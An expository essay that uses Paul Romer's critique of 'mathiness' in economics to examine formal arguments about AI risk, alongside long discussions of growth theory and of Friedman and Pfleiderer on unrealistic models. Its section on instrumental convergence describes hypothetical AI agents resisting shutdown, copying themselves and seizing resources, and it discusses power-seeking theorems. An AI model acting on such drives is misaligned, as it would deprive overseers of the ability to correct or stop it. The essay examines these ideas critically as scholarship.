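# What the critique of mathiness in economics teaches about formal arguments for AI risk

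## What is mathiness, and where does AI risk theory use mathematics?

In economics, mathiness is writing that mixes equations and ordinary language so loosely that readers cannot tell which claims the equations support. The economist Paul Romer gave the word this sense in 2015, in a short article on theories of economic growth. So many readers misunderstood him that he wrote blog posts explaining what he had not meant.

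The idea applies to AI because several well-known arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous rely on mathematics, much of it borrowed from economics. Some arguments that it will be safe also rely on mathematics. In both cases, the mathematics may be correct and the conclusion about the world still false.

### Models, theorems and three links

A model is a set of explicit assumptions, usually in symbols, from which people derive conclusions. A theorem is a conclusion that follows from its assumptions by logic alone. It has the form "if these things hold, then so does this", and it is true even if the assumptions never hold in the real world. People draw false claims from true theorems by leaving out the assumptions, or by using a word in one sense in the theorem and in another when they apply it to the world.

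Suppose a family is driving to a wedding 120 kilometres away that starts at noon. They model the trip as a car covering *d* kilometres at a constant speed of *v* kilometres an hour, so the time is *t* = *d*/*v*. At 60 kilometres an hour, *t* is two hours, so they decide to leave at ten.

The *derivation*, the link from assumptions to theorem, can be wrong. Suppose the first 60 kilometres run through towns, at 40 kilometres an hour, and the other 60 along a motorway, at 80. Somebody averages the two speeds to get 60 and wrongly concludes that the drive takes two hours. The towns take an hour and a half and the motorway 45 minutes, so the family arrives at a quarter past twelve.

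Even if the car does hold 60 all the way, the *translation* between symbols and ordinary words can still fail. In the equation, *t* counts the hours during which the car is moving. The family says "the journey takes two hours", but people usually use "journey" to mean everything from the front door to the pew, including the stop for petrol and the search for a parking space. The arithmetic is right and the car does what the model assumes, but the two hours cover only the driving.

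So they say "driving time" and allow twenty minutes for the rest. On the day, roadworks hold the car to 40 kilometres an hour and the drive takes three hours. This is a failure of *application*, the link between the model and the world. The equation is as true as ever, but 60 was the wrong speed for that road on that Saturday. (No car holds a constant speed, of course. The model is still a good one if the error comes to a few minutes.)

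Each fault needs its own repair, and rechecking a calculation does not show whether its assumptions are true, however advanced the mathematics. Researchers can now write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and AI safety has begun to use it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, cites a project that formalises in Lean the theory of cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. Such a check shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Somebody still has to ask whether "cooperation" in the proof means what readers take it to mean, and whether real systems resemble the programs in it.

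### What Romer meant, and what he did not

Romer (2015), in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, described mathiness as a style that combines words and symbols, as mathematical theory does, but leaves "ample room for slippage" between the two, and between theoretical and empirical claims. A paper can therefore go wrong either in translating between words and symbols or in applying its theory to evidence.

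Romer's model of good practice is Robert Solow's 1956 growth theory. Solow tied the word "capital" to one variable in his equations, to figures in the national accounts, and to machines and buildings that anyone can see, so a reader who doubts a claim about capital knows where to check it. Romer expects readers of a mathematical article to verify the three links, which he describes as a correct formal argument, a tight fit between words and symbols, and concepts that have consequences for measurement.

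Romer objects to a style that lets people draw conclusions that do not follow from the model they have written down. The word "mathiness" is easy to overuse, because almost anyone who dislikes equations can apply it to them. *Mathiness and Academic Identity* includes a true-or-false quiz about Romer's views in which every answer is "false". He does not count errors as mathiness, since everyone who does mathematics makes them. He does not count unrealistic assumptions either, and he defends the right of Robert Lucas, one of the economists he criticises, to explore a model in which everything anyone will ever know is already known to someone alive today. Nor does he object to difficulty or abstraction. He wants economists to use more mathematics, and he holds up Gérard Debreu, among the most abstract of economic theorists, as an example of precision.

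A text can do this without containing a false sentence. Romer's later post *Freshwater Feedback Part 1* adds that words and symbols also diverge when an author describes only some of the formal results in prose and leaves readers to find the inconvenient ones. He reports that people sympathetic to those he had criticised replied that anyone could examine the mathematics, and that the authors had no duty to include a warning that would weaken their case. That defence has some force among specialists who read each other's proofs, but much less when the audience includes officials and journalists, as it does for AI risk.

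Romer also thought the economists he named were defending the identity of an academic camp. This claim about motive is harder to establish, and the rest of his case does not depend on it. He allows that authors can use the style to persuade themselves, and a reader can compare an author's words with the equations without knowing what the author hoped to achieve.

### How the word reached machine learning

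Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, brought Romer's term "mathiness" into the study of AI. The paper, written for a workshop on debates in machine learning, lists mathiness among four bad habits of the field. Lipton recalled that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague told him a paper of his needed more equations. The colleague was describing what reviewers reward, not defending it.

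Some of the examples come from their own work. Jacob Steinhardt admitted that he had put a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" into a paper where it had little to do with the proposed algorithm. Another example is Adam, a very widely used method for training neural networks. The paper that introduced it included a theorem that the method converges on convex problems, roughly those shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the paper's own experiments were largely on non-convex problems. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, but this is arguably the smaller fault, because even a correct proof would have covered only convex problems.

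Lipton and Steinhardt use "mathiness" more broadly than Romer, who was concerned with invalid inferences. They also count theorems that serve only to make a paper seem deep.

Their paper discusses AI risk theory at one point, though not as an example of mathiness. It criticises an equation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In the equation, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the "optimisation power" applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. They object that "intelligence" and "optimisation power" are suitcase words, Marvin Minsky's term for words with many meanings packed into them, and that the equation treats each as a single number.

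In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) note in Bostrom's defence that he explicitly called this way of writing the quantities a heuristic. They then raise a related objection to claims that the ability to design AI grows in proportion to intelligence. Such claims require intelligence to be a quantity that can be multiplied. If people can only rank systems by intelligence, as runners are ranked by finishing order, then "ten per cent more intelligent" has no meaning, and neither does the law of proportion. Whether intelligence is such a quantity is a question about translating words into mathematics, which further algebra can't answer.

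### The vocabulary of AI risk arguments

In this literature, an *agent* is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whether it is built from neural networks or something else. A *final goal* is one the agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal.

Economists represent an agent's goals with a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When an option's outcome is uncertain, its *expected utility* is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. An *expected utility maximiser* is an agent whose choices one can describe as picking the option with the highest expected utility, whether or not it does the calculation. For example, it would choose a sure outcome worth 6 over a coin toss between outcomes worth 10 and 0, because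 the toss has an expected utility of 5.

Computer scientists more often use a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state. A *policy* says which action to take in each state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards along the way, counting later ones for less by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

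*R*(*s*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂) + …

An *optimal policy* is one for which this sum, averaged over chance, is as large as possible.

A robot in a corridor can either enter a workshop and stay there, or press its own off switch, which leads to a state it can never leave. Suppose the reward is 1 for each step in the workshop and 0 everywhere else, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Entering the workshop is then worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, and pressing the switch is worth 0. If the robot is instead rewarded only for being off, the optimal policy is to press the switch at once. Whether the optimal policy keeps this robot on depends entirely on the reward function, so any general claim about what optimal agents do must specify which reward functions it covers.

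"Reward" has a second meaning that causes confusion. In reinforcement learning, developers run a system on a task, score its behaviour with what they call a reward, and adjust the system to score better. Bales and colleagues point out that training a system this way does not settle whether the finished system has goals of its own, let alone which ones. They describe a system that learned to pick up shields while collecting virtual apples and dodging monsters, and kept picking them up in places where there were no monsters. Anyone who reads a theorem about reward functions as a theorem about what a trained system wants is adding an assumption that the theorem does not contain.

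### Instrumental convergence

Much of AI risk theory rests on an idea that its proponents first argued in plain prose. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) claimed that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, gave the example of a robot that plays chess. If somebody turns the robot off, it plays no more games. Any action that lets people turn it off therefore scores very badly by the robot's own values, so it will try to stop people from turning it off. It will also try to copy itself to other machines and take resources. The robot will do these things without being programmed to fear death, as long as it wants to play chess and can foresee the consequences of its actions.

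Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that some instrumental goals would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He paired this thesis with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. It implies that a very intelligent system need not be kind, but it doesn't imply anything about which goals a system is likely to have.

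Bostrom is more careful than Omohundro. Omohundro says that a robot will resist, while Bostrom says that agents would care about survival to some degree under a fairly wide range of conditions. He also lists exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust its promises, or it might have little use for more intelligence if it can get good advice. He disliked the word "drive" because people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, even though doing so keeps them out of trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

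Even in this careful form, the thesis combines a claim about what would be useful to an agent with a claim about what agents will probably do. The second claim also requires that an agent see that the means is useful, and that the means' drawbacks not outweigh its benefits. The legal scholar Peter Salib, whose argument Bales and colleagues report, thinks self-improvement may not meet the last requirement, because an AI that could not control the goals of its improved successor would have reason not to improve itself.

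### Three families of formal argument

*Power-seeking theorems* restate instrumental convergence in terms of Markov decision processes (MDPs). In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They don't extend the result from optimal policies to the policies that real systems learn, which they leave to later work. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad groups their result with several others from 2015 to 2023, and asks how much they collectively show about the danger to humanity.

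*Coherence arguments* try to show that a capable agent must be an expected utility maximiser. Omohundro imagines somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, using up time and energy without ending up any better off by their own standards. He appeals to a theorem from economics on which any agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility is open to losses of this kind, and he expects a self-improving AI to remove such weaknesses from itself. Bostrom, who shares much of his worry, doubted that this gives agents a general reason to make their beliefs coherent, since an agent that never bets, or never meets a clever bookmaker, loses little by having a few incoherent beliefs.

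*Impossibility theorems* prove that nothing can satisfy every condition on a given list. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions. Some writers use Turing's result to argue that nobody could guarantee that a highly capable AI would stay contained, and Arrow's to argue that no AI could be faithful to everyone's values at once.

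## What did Romer find wrong in growth theory?

Most of Romer's examples come from a dispute over how a market economy pays for new ideas. An idea is *nonrival*: any number of people can use it at once, so it is worth more in a larger market. Romer illustrates this with the mobile phone. In the simplest version of his model, the phone's benefit is proportional to the number of potential users, so going from a village of a hundred people to a connected world of ten billion multiplies the benefit by a hundred million. A monopolist who charged twice the cost of production would reduce the benefit by only a quarter.

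But somebody must have a reason to invent the phone. Suppose a firm can double its output by doubling its workers and machines while using the same design. If firms are *price-takers*, meaning that none of them can influence the market price, paying for workers and machines uses up all the revenue and leaves nothing to reward the designer. Since 1990 Romer has therefore favoured models of *monopolistic competition*, in which an inventor can charge more than cost. Several prominent economists stayed with price-taking, including Robert Lucas, Romer's doctoral adviser. Romer accuses them of defending it with mathiness, though his cases differ a good deal in strength.

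### An input called "location"

In a 2010 paper on the US current account, Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott added a new input to production and named it "location". Economists who study geography had already given that word a precise meaning, but it does not carry over to McGrattan and Prescott's equations, which are different. Romer objects that their "location" has no unit of measurement and refers to nothing anyone could observe. McGrattan and Prescott also assume, without explanation, that a country's supply of location is proportional to its population. Romer asks why an extra resident should raise output if the number of workers stays the same.

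In a blog post, *Ed Prescott is No Robert Solow, No Gary Becker*, Romer goes further and calls parts of the theory gibberish. McGrattan and Prescott define a unit of "technology capital", such as a brand, as a set of technologies, one for each location. Romer asks what two or ten sets of technologies could mean. This seems unfair, since sets can be counted, as when a shop sells ten sets of cutlery. He also calculates that Wal-Mart must be using more than 300 million units, one for each American, although its brand is supposed to be a single unit. But he quotes McGrattan and Prescott saying that a firm can use technology capital in many locations at once, so one unit might serve every store. His question about the retiree and the child is harder to answer, because nothing in the equations links people to places of production.

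The economics blogger Noah Smith, on Noahpinion, doubted that "location" is much worse than "human capital", a concept Romer admires. Nobody can buy a worker's skills separately from the worker, so economists have no clean way to measure the total stock of human capital. Romer replied that Gary Becker's theory of human capital had immediate implications for data on wages, and he offered to bet $10,000 that "location" would never lead to a revision of official US statistics. In *Valid criticism of things I've written about mathiness*, however, Romer agreed with another critic that he should have left the gap between theory and evidence out of his definition of mathiness. Under that narrower definition, a variable that nobody can measure counts as mathiness only if the words about it also do not match the equations.

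### The monopolist who takes the price as given

Michele Boldrin and David Levine built a model of what they call perfectly competitive innovation. The innovator is the only seller of a new good in the first period, but they assume that this seller takes the good's price as given.

Waldmann's *Thoughts on Euler's Theorem Denialism* (2015) separates two meanings of "price-taking". A firm may choose its output as if the price were fixed, or it may be unable to affect the price. The two are equivalent for firms that rationally maximise profit. Boldrin and Levine's innovator is a price-taker only in the first sense, because a sole seller can usually raise the price by selling less.

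The abstract of an early version, *Perfectly Competitive Innovation* (Boldrin and Levine, 2002), presents the model as a challenge to the established view that innovation needs monopoly power. Romer's own rule is that an odd assumption is not mathiness, so Boldrin and Levine were free to explore such a model. His stronger complaint is about the title. "Perfectly competitive" reminds economists of well-known theorems about markets in which no seller has any power over the price, and those theorems do not describe a market with one seller.

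Romer also says that some of Boldrin and Levine's prose remarks are false and have no formal argument in the paper to support them. For example, they deny that competition always eliminates the gap between a price and the cost of making one more unit. Romer answers that in a price-taking market, any earnings from this gap, called rents, are really payment for some input in fixed supply, so they cannot reward an idea. He thinks Boldrin and Levine would have caught the error if they had written the argument out in symbols.

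### Books, blueprints and a faulty proof

In a 2009 paper, Lucas wrote that economists know how to include knowledge "embodied" in books, blueprints and machines in a growth model, and know that such knowledge does not "by itself" sustain growth. Romer points out that it does sustain growth in any model where the variety or quality of capital goods keeps rising. The economist Brad DeLong, in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Over at Project Syndicate*, adds that Lucas's statement holds only if the return on this kind of capital eventually falls to zero as it accumulates.

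Andolfatto (2015), an economist who defended Lucas, thought this dispute was about wording. He asked whether everyone would have been satisfied if Lucas had written "not necessarily".

Romer, in *Why the Mathiness in Lucas (2009) Matters*, replied that the sentence distracts readers from a weakness in Lucas's own model. In that model, people learn only by meeting somebody more productive, and there is already somebody at every level of productivity, however high. It therefore includes someone Romer calls "Mr. Googolplex", who is a googolplex times as productive as the average worker. If he could put what he knows in a book and send everyone a copy, output would rise by a factor of a googolplex. The model gives sensible growth rates only because nobody in it can write books. This criticism is substantial, and a reader can accept it without accepting Romer's further claim that Lucas wrote the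 sentence to hide the problem.

The same paper contains a mathematical mistake that Romer does not count as mathiness. One step of a proof requires α/γ to be less than 1, where α and γ are two of the model's positive parameters. But an equation on the same page, γ = αγ/(γ + δ), implies that α = γ + δ. Since δ is also positive, α/γ must be greater than 1. The error is in the derivation. The words and symbols agree, and a person or proof-checking software can find the error in a minute by checking the algebra. Romer was worried because no colleague, referee or editor had noticed it.

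### Two limits in Lucas and Moll

Romer's strongest case is against *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (Lucas and Moll, 2014). People in the model divide their time between producing goods and looking for others to learn from. Anyone who meets a more productive person adopts that person's productivity. Growth can continue forever only if there is always someone more productive to meet, so Lucas and Moll assume that the initial distribution of productivity has a "Pareto tail", with some people above any given level.

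They acknowledge that, taken literally, this means all knowledge exists at the start. For readers who find that hard to accept, they offer another interpretation, in which knowledge is limited at first but new knowledge arrives "at arbitrarily low frequency". They argue that this version is "observationally equivalent" to the original.

Write β for the rate at which new knowledge arrives, and *g*(β, *T*) for the growth rate at date *T*. Suppose first that β stays fixed while *T* goes to infinity. However small β is, new knowledge eventually arrives and spreads, and growth approaches the same rate γ, about 2% a year, as in the original model. Since β has no effect on this long-run rate, letting β shrink afterwards changes nothing:

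lim(β→0) lim(*T*→∞) *g*(β, *T*) = γ

Now fix the date and let β shrink first. Less and less new knowledge has arrived by then, and growth falls to zero. This is true of every date, so moving the date into the distant future afterwards does not help:

lim(*T*→∞) lim(β→0) *g*(β, *T*) = 0

A simpler economy shows why the order matters. Suppose it does not grow at all until a single new idea arrives, and then grows at 2% a year for ever. If the idea arrives at a rate of β per year, the chance that it has come by year *T* is 1 − e^(−β*T*):

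| Arrival rate β (per year) | Arrived by year 200 | By year 10,000 | By year 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 2% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 0.2% | 10% | 100% |

The chance approaches 100% along any row (the entries of 100% are rounded), but it would approach zero down any column if the table continued, even in the column for year 1,000,000. With β at 0.0001, the average wait for the idea is 10,000 years, and the chance that it arrives within 200 years is about 2%. The average growth rate in year 200 is then 2% of 2%, or 0.04% a year. Someone living in that economy would almost certainly see no growth.

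In Lucas and Moll's model, β is the rate at which each person draws on an outside source of ideas, rather than the arrival rate of one idea for the whole economy, so growth builds up gradually. The order of the limits matters there too, as Romer states in *Appendix*, the online supplement to his article. For any date, however distant, and any positive growth rate, however small, growth stays below that rate until that date if β is low enough. His graphs of the model show growth in year 300 falling from nearly 2% to nearly zero as β decreases.

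Lucas and Moll do define observational equivalence, in a later section of the paper, as identical behaviour in the long-run limit, and their claim is correct in that sense. But every observation happens at some date, so two economies can share a limit and still look completely different to anyone who measures them. Lucas and Moll's evidence for 2% growth covers only the decades since the Second World War, in the United States and other rich countries.

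The physicist Jason Smith, on his blog Information Transfer Economics (2015), accused Romer of mathiness in return. He argued that the model's only natural unit of time is 1/β, the typical wait between new ideas, so the sensible case is a date much later than 1/β. Taking β to zero first describes an unrealistic economy in which knowledge never arrives. This is a good defence of a model in which ideas arrive every few years. It does not justify the phrase "arbitrarily low frequency", which leads readers to imagine a wait of 10,000 years or ten million and then compare the result with decades of data.

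Lucas and Moll also describe an alternative that avoids the problem. In Erzo Luttmer's 2012 model, small random shocks continually change each person's productivity, and long-run growth is μ√(2α), where μ measures the size of the shocks and α the rate at which people meet. As μ shrinks to zero, so does growth. For their own version, Lucas and Moll could have avoided the problem by adding that the long-run growth rate doesn't depend on β, but the time it takes to reach that rate does, and has no upper limit. Romer says that he and others pointed out the problem before publication, and that Lucas and Moll kept the claim.

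### The market for lemons

To explain why people outside growth theory should care about mathiness, Romer borrows an idea that George Akerlof made famous in 1970 with the example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only an average price for either. Owners of good cars then stop selling, so the average quality falls, and the price falls with it.

In Romer's version, readers take the place of buyers, and the effort of working through a paper takes the place of money. A few papers full of mathiness do little harm, because readers still find it worthwhile to check the mathematics. If checking wastes their time too often, they stop taking any paper with symbols in it seriously, even the good ones. Authors then have no reason to do the hard work of connecting words to equations, so only mathiness remains, which is easy to produce and at best entertaining.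 Romer compares the result to a card trick, where everybody expects sleight of hand and explaining it would be rude.

He thinks growth theory may already have reached this point. As evidence, he cites the unnoticed mistake in Lucas's proof, the publication of Lucas and Moll's claim, and Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman's work on wealth. In Piketty and Zucman's model, the ratio of wealth to income equals the saving rate divided by the growth rate, so halving growth doubles the ratio. The formula uses net saving, meaning saving after replacing worn-out capital. If capital wears out at 3% a year and growth falls from 3% to 1.5%, keeping net saving at 10% means raising gross saving from 18% to 25% of income. Romer learned more about this from Per Krusell and Anthony Smith. He praises Piketty and Zucman's data and suggests that they left out theoretical detail because readers no longer expect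 it.

DeLong, in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality*, thought the label "mathiness" belonged to Krusell and Smith instead. They had assumed that capital wears out at 10% a year. At that rate, a country whose capital is worth seven years of output, as France's was before the First World War, would have to spend 70% of its output on replacing it. Piketty's own estimates of the rate were between 1% and 2%. Krusell and Smith later lowered their figure, though DeLong still found it more than twice too high. His objection to the number is strong, but an unrealistic number isn't mathiness in Romer's sense. Romer and DeLong agree on so much, yet they apply the word to opposite sides of the same exchange, so it is more useful to argue about the depreciation rate than about the label.

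Noah Smith questioned whether the market for mathematical theory had ever been healthier. He thinks macroeconomists have long used mathematics to help tell stories, and that Solow's model is a rare exception. If he is right, the connections between words and symbols in macroeconomics have been loose for decades without causing the collapse Romer fears. That would be evidence against Romer's forecast, but it would not excuse the papers he criticized.

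In Digitopoly's *Mathiness*, Joshua Gans thought the claim that sloppiness was growing was plausible and worth testing, and he described two experiences of his own. As a student, he had to justify treating each firm in a model as infinitely small, which other economists did without comment, and he found the justification in a footnote by Romer. Later, he relied on a published theorem that turned out to be false. A journal rejected his paper, while the paper containing the theorem stayed in print without a correction. As Gans says, neither experience shows how common the problem is.

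### The charge of academic politics

In *My Paper "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth"*, Romer compares growth theorists who assume price-taking and those who assume monopolistic competition to astronomers who disagreed about whether the earth or the sun was at the centre of the solar system. After more than two decades, he writes, the two camps of economists had made no progress towards agreement and hardly seemed to care. He takes this as a sign that some of them were defending a group identity. But scientists can also disagree for decades because the evidence is weak, and growth theorists have few long historical records to work with.

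DeLong gives a more political history of the charge in *Noah Smith, Paul Romer, "Mathiness", and Baking the Politics into the Microfoundations* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth). He thinks the Chicago economist George Stigler insisted on perfect competition because models without it gave government planners an excuse to intervene. Romer accepts that this was once a motive, but considers today's dispute purely academic.

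Andolfatto, who had used price-taking in his own work on growth, said he chose it for convenience and doubted that changing it would have altered his main results. He added that assuming price-taking does not determine a model's policy implications. In Lucas and Moll's model, for example, people search too little for new ideas because they ignore the benefit to others, and Lucas and Moll work out taxes and subsidies to correct this.

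In *Needs More Math Needs More Cowbell*, Romer described a test of his position. His opponents would openly defend the papers if he was wrong and attack his character anonymously if he was right. The early response made him more confident. The test is poor because people can have many reasons for not answering an accusation in public. Andolfatto and Jason Smith also disputed his claims openly.

In a passage that DeLong reproduced in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Romer reports that the sympathisers who told him authors need not warn readers agreed that Lucas and Moll had strategically left some properties of the mathematics out of the prose. They thought all economists do this. If Romer's account is accurate, they accepted his reading of the text but disagreed with him about what authors should tell readers.

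Romer presents the economist Joan Robinson's campaign against the standard concept of capital as academic politics, in contrast to Solow's science. Econlib's *Did Paul Romer Just Call for a Witch Hunt* objects that he offers no evidence about her motives, and that she was right that economists cannot add different kinds of capital into one quantity. The objection matters because "capital" is Romer's main example of a word with a precise meaning.

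Gans found the political part of the argument "murkier" than the part about sloppiness, and suggested a simpler cause. Theorists compete for limited space in leading journals, and this competition favours big papers with big implications over slow work on the details. That would produce the same loose connections between words and symbols even if no one were defending a camp.

Romer agreed that his own motives were irrelevant and that the discussion should focus on the internal logic of the models. If we also ignore the motives of the people he accused, the case against Lucas and Moll is unaffected, because a reader can calculate the two limits without knowing why anybody preferred one of them. Lucas's sentence about books is still false as a general statement, but "not necessarily" would correct it. The charge against Boldrin and Levine reduces to a misleading title and a disputed claim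 about rents, and the charge against McGrattan and Prescott to an unexplained link between population and production. The lemons argument doesn't depend on bad faith either, since an honest author also has less reason to take care when nobody checks, but Romer supports it with only a few examples.

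## When may a model with unrealistic assumptions guide a decision?

Romer does not count an unrealistic assumption as mathiness. A model's words can match its symbols even when its assumptions are absurd, so anyone who wants to act on its conclusion needs a further test. Milton Friedman gave economists the best-known one in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that we should judge a theory by whether its predictions are accurate enough for our purpose, and that we cannot settle this by asking whether its assumptions are realistic.

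### Friedman's falling ball

Friedman begins with the physics formula *s* = ½*gt*², which gives the distance *s* that an object falls in a vacuum in *t* seconds, where *g* is a constant. People also use it for balls dropped from roofs, although the air pressure there is about 15 pounds per square inch, not zero. Friedman thinks it is foolish to ask whether 15 is close enough to zero without saying what is falling. At that pressure, the formula gives nearly the right time for a compact ball but a badly wrong one for a feather. It also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, even though the thinner air there is closer to a vacuum.

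A theory can never be completely realistic. A complete account of the wheat market would include the colour of each trader's eyes. Friedman argues that a critic who says costs matter and eye colour doesn't can only know this by comparing predictions made with and without each.

Friedman then applies the same reasoning to behaviour. Leaves grow on a tree as if each were seeking the most sunlight, and an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion. Firms, he says, likewise behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products and calculated how to earn the most. In his view, it does not matter how managers really decide, because firms whose habits happen to bring them close to the best choice will grow and the others will lose resources. He adds that the hypothesis has survived countless uses, though he admits that this evidence is scattered and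 hard to document.

Friedman did not quite hold that assumptions never matter, though economists often cite his essay for this cruder rule. He wrote that unrealistic assumptions do not guarantee a good theory, and that a statement of where a formula works is part of the theory. The philosopher Uskali Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, finds the essay so inconsistent that readers can build several positions from it, including the view that theories should describe the world truly.

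Even someone who judges a model only by its predictions has to check some assumptions. *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions* (Melitz, 1965) separates the assumptions that generate a hypothesis from the auxiliary ones, which describe the conditions of the test. If the auxiliary assumptions are false, every test result is weaker evidence about the hypothesis. For example, timing a falling ball with a faulty stopwatch reveals little about the formula for its fall, whether or not the measured time matches the prediction.

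### From the bookshelf to the world

*Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020), which appeared earlier in Spanish as *Camaleones* (Pfleiderer, 2014), argues that economists have used Friedman's argument to protect bad models. Pfleiderer has no objection to a *bookshelf model*, which shows only that some conclusions follow from some assumptions, however strange it is. But when somebody uses the model to explain the world or recommend a policy, he wants it to pass through a *filter* of background knowledge first, to check whether its assumptions are consistent with what we know and whether it leaves out anything of major importance.

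A model becomes a *chameleon* when people use it without this check. An economist, Q, publishes a model in which X is true. Other people write "Q shows that X", which should mean "Q shows that X follows from certain assumptions", but some of them soon treat X as a fact about the economy. If a sceptic questions the assumptions, they answer that it is only a model and all models simplify. Afterwards they go back to citing X as a reason for policy, though Q may never have intended the model to be used this way.

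A reader can catch mathiness, such as Lucas and Moll's slip, by comparing the words with the equations. A chameleon model can pass that check because its fault lies in how it is applied, so a reader needs some knowledge of the world to find it.

Pfleiderer illustrates this with a parody of a paper in the dispute over how much banks should borrow. In an imaginary article, "Bacardi and Mondavi" prove that people should drink alcohol whenever they are awake. Their model includes the pleasure of drinking but leaves out liver disease, drunk driving and lost jobs. They list these omissions, and their conclusion follows from the model.

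A theorist can decide on a conclusion and then work backwards to find assumptions that imply it. Pfleiderer calls this *theoretical cherry-picking*, by analogy with researchers who report only the data that suit them. It can be useful, since it shows what would have to be true for the conclusion to hold, and theorists can also do it without noticing. But if a skilled theorist can construct a model for almost any conclusion, the existence of a model for a particular conclusion is very weak evidence that the conclusion is true.

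### Why a record of good predictions is not enough

Taken literally, Friedman's rule would require economists to accept any model that predicts well. Pfleiderer imagines one in which the average height of the men who win Oscars determines the next year's inflation. Given enough formulas to choose from, somebody will find one like this that fits the past. Friedman asked for predictions about events not yet observed, which removes most of the bad formulas but not all. Suppose researchers try a million worthless formulas, each with an even chance of correctly predicting whether inflation will rise or fall in a given year. After ten years of predictions, nearly a thousand will have a perfect record.

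Nobody would use the Oscar model to set interest rates by the height of actors, and Pfleiderer says this is because we already know how unlikely the connection is. In probability terms, the filter is a *prior*, the degree of belief somebody has in a claim before seeing new evidence. If an analyst gives the Oscar model a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, ten correct predictions in a row multiply the odds by at most 1,024, because coin flips would get all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts. The chance is then about one in a million. In one passage Pfleiderer sets this prior at exactly zero, which is a mistake because no evidence could then raise it. Elsewhere he says, more sensibly, that it would take an extraordinary amount of data to change a reasonable person's mind.

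Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reject the filter. They think economists should rigorously test a doubtful model wherever possible rather than rule it out in advance, and they describe a method for doing this in macroeconomics. Their objection has some merit, because people's background knowledge differs. Friedman remarked that an economist would find it easier than a sociologist to believe that competition reduces discrimination by employers, since each is used to different theories. The filter could simply protect a profession's habits if only that profession applies it.

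But a good test is not always possible. Colleagues had already told Pfleiderer that they could not judge some theory until somebody ran the decisive test, but most of them rolled their eyes when he asked what the test would be. To show where this attitude leads, he invented a theory that banks have complicated debts to keep their managers too busy to steal. The theory makes the testable prediction that debts will become more complicated when opportunities for theft increase. No suitable test is likely to come along, and nobody should take the theory seriously in the meantime, because managers who choose the debts would have little reason to choose ones that stop them from stealing. Hatcher and Minford are right to prefer a good test when one exists, but when none does, treating all untested models as equals means ignoring most of what we know.

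### When "as if" works

Pfleiderer accepts Friedman's description of the billiard player, but only because of two facts about billiards. First, a player who trains for 10,000 hours at a hundred shots an hour makes a million shots and sees the result of each almost at once. Second, we know exactly what game he is playing, so physicists who know the table, the balls and the rules will all independently arrive at the same formula for a shot.

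Some models assume that a finance director deciding how much a company should borrow acts as if solving an optimisation problem so hard that researchers spend weeks or months writing the program to solve it. A real finance director makes only a few such big decisions a year and may never find out whether they were right. Economists are also unsure whether the director is trying to maximise value for shareholders or pursue something the managers want for themselves, so economists working separately would produce conflicting formulas.

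Some of Pfleiderer's colleagues reply that individual errors cancel out on average, as they do when a crowd guesses the number of sweets in a jar. He answers that averaging helps only if people have some ability to estimate the answer. Even a ten-year-old can make a reasonable guess about a jar of sweets. But if a million people guess the digit of π that is 10¹⁰⁰ places after the decimal point, their average is no more informative than any single guess.

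He suggests asking finance directors what they do. Friedman thought such surveys nearly useless as tests, like asking octogenarians how they lived so long. People do give poor accounts of their own reasons, but an interview can still reveal whether they have the information the model requires. Finding that they lack it would be enough to weaken some "as if" claims.

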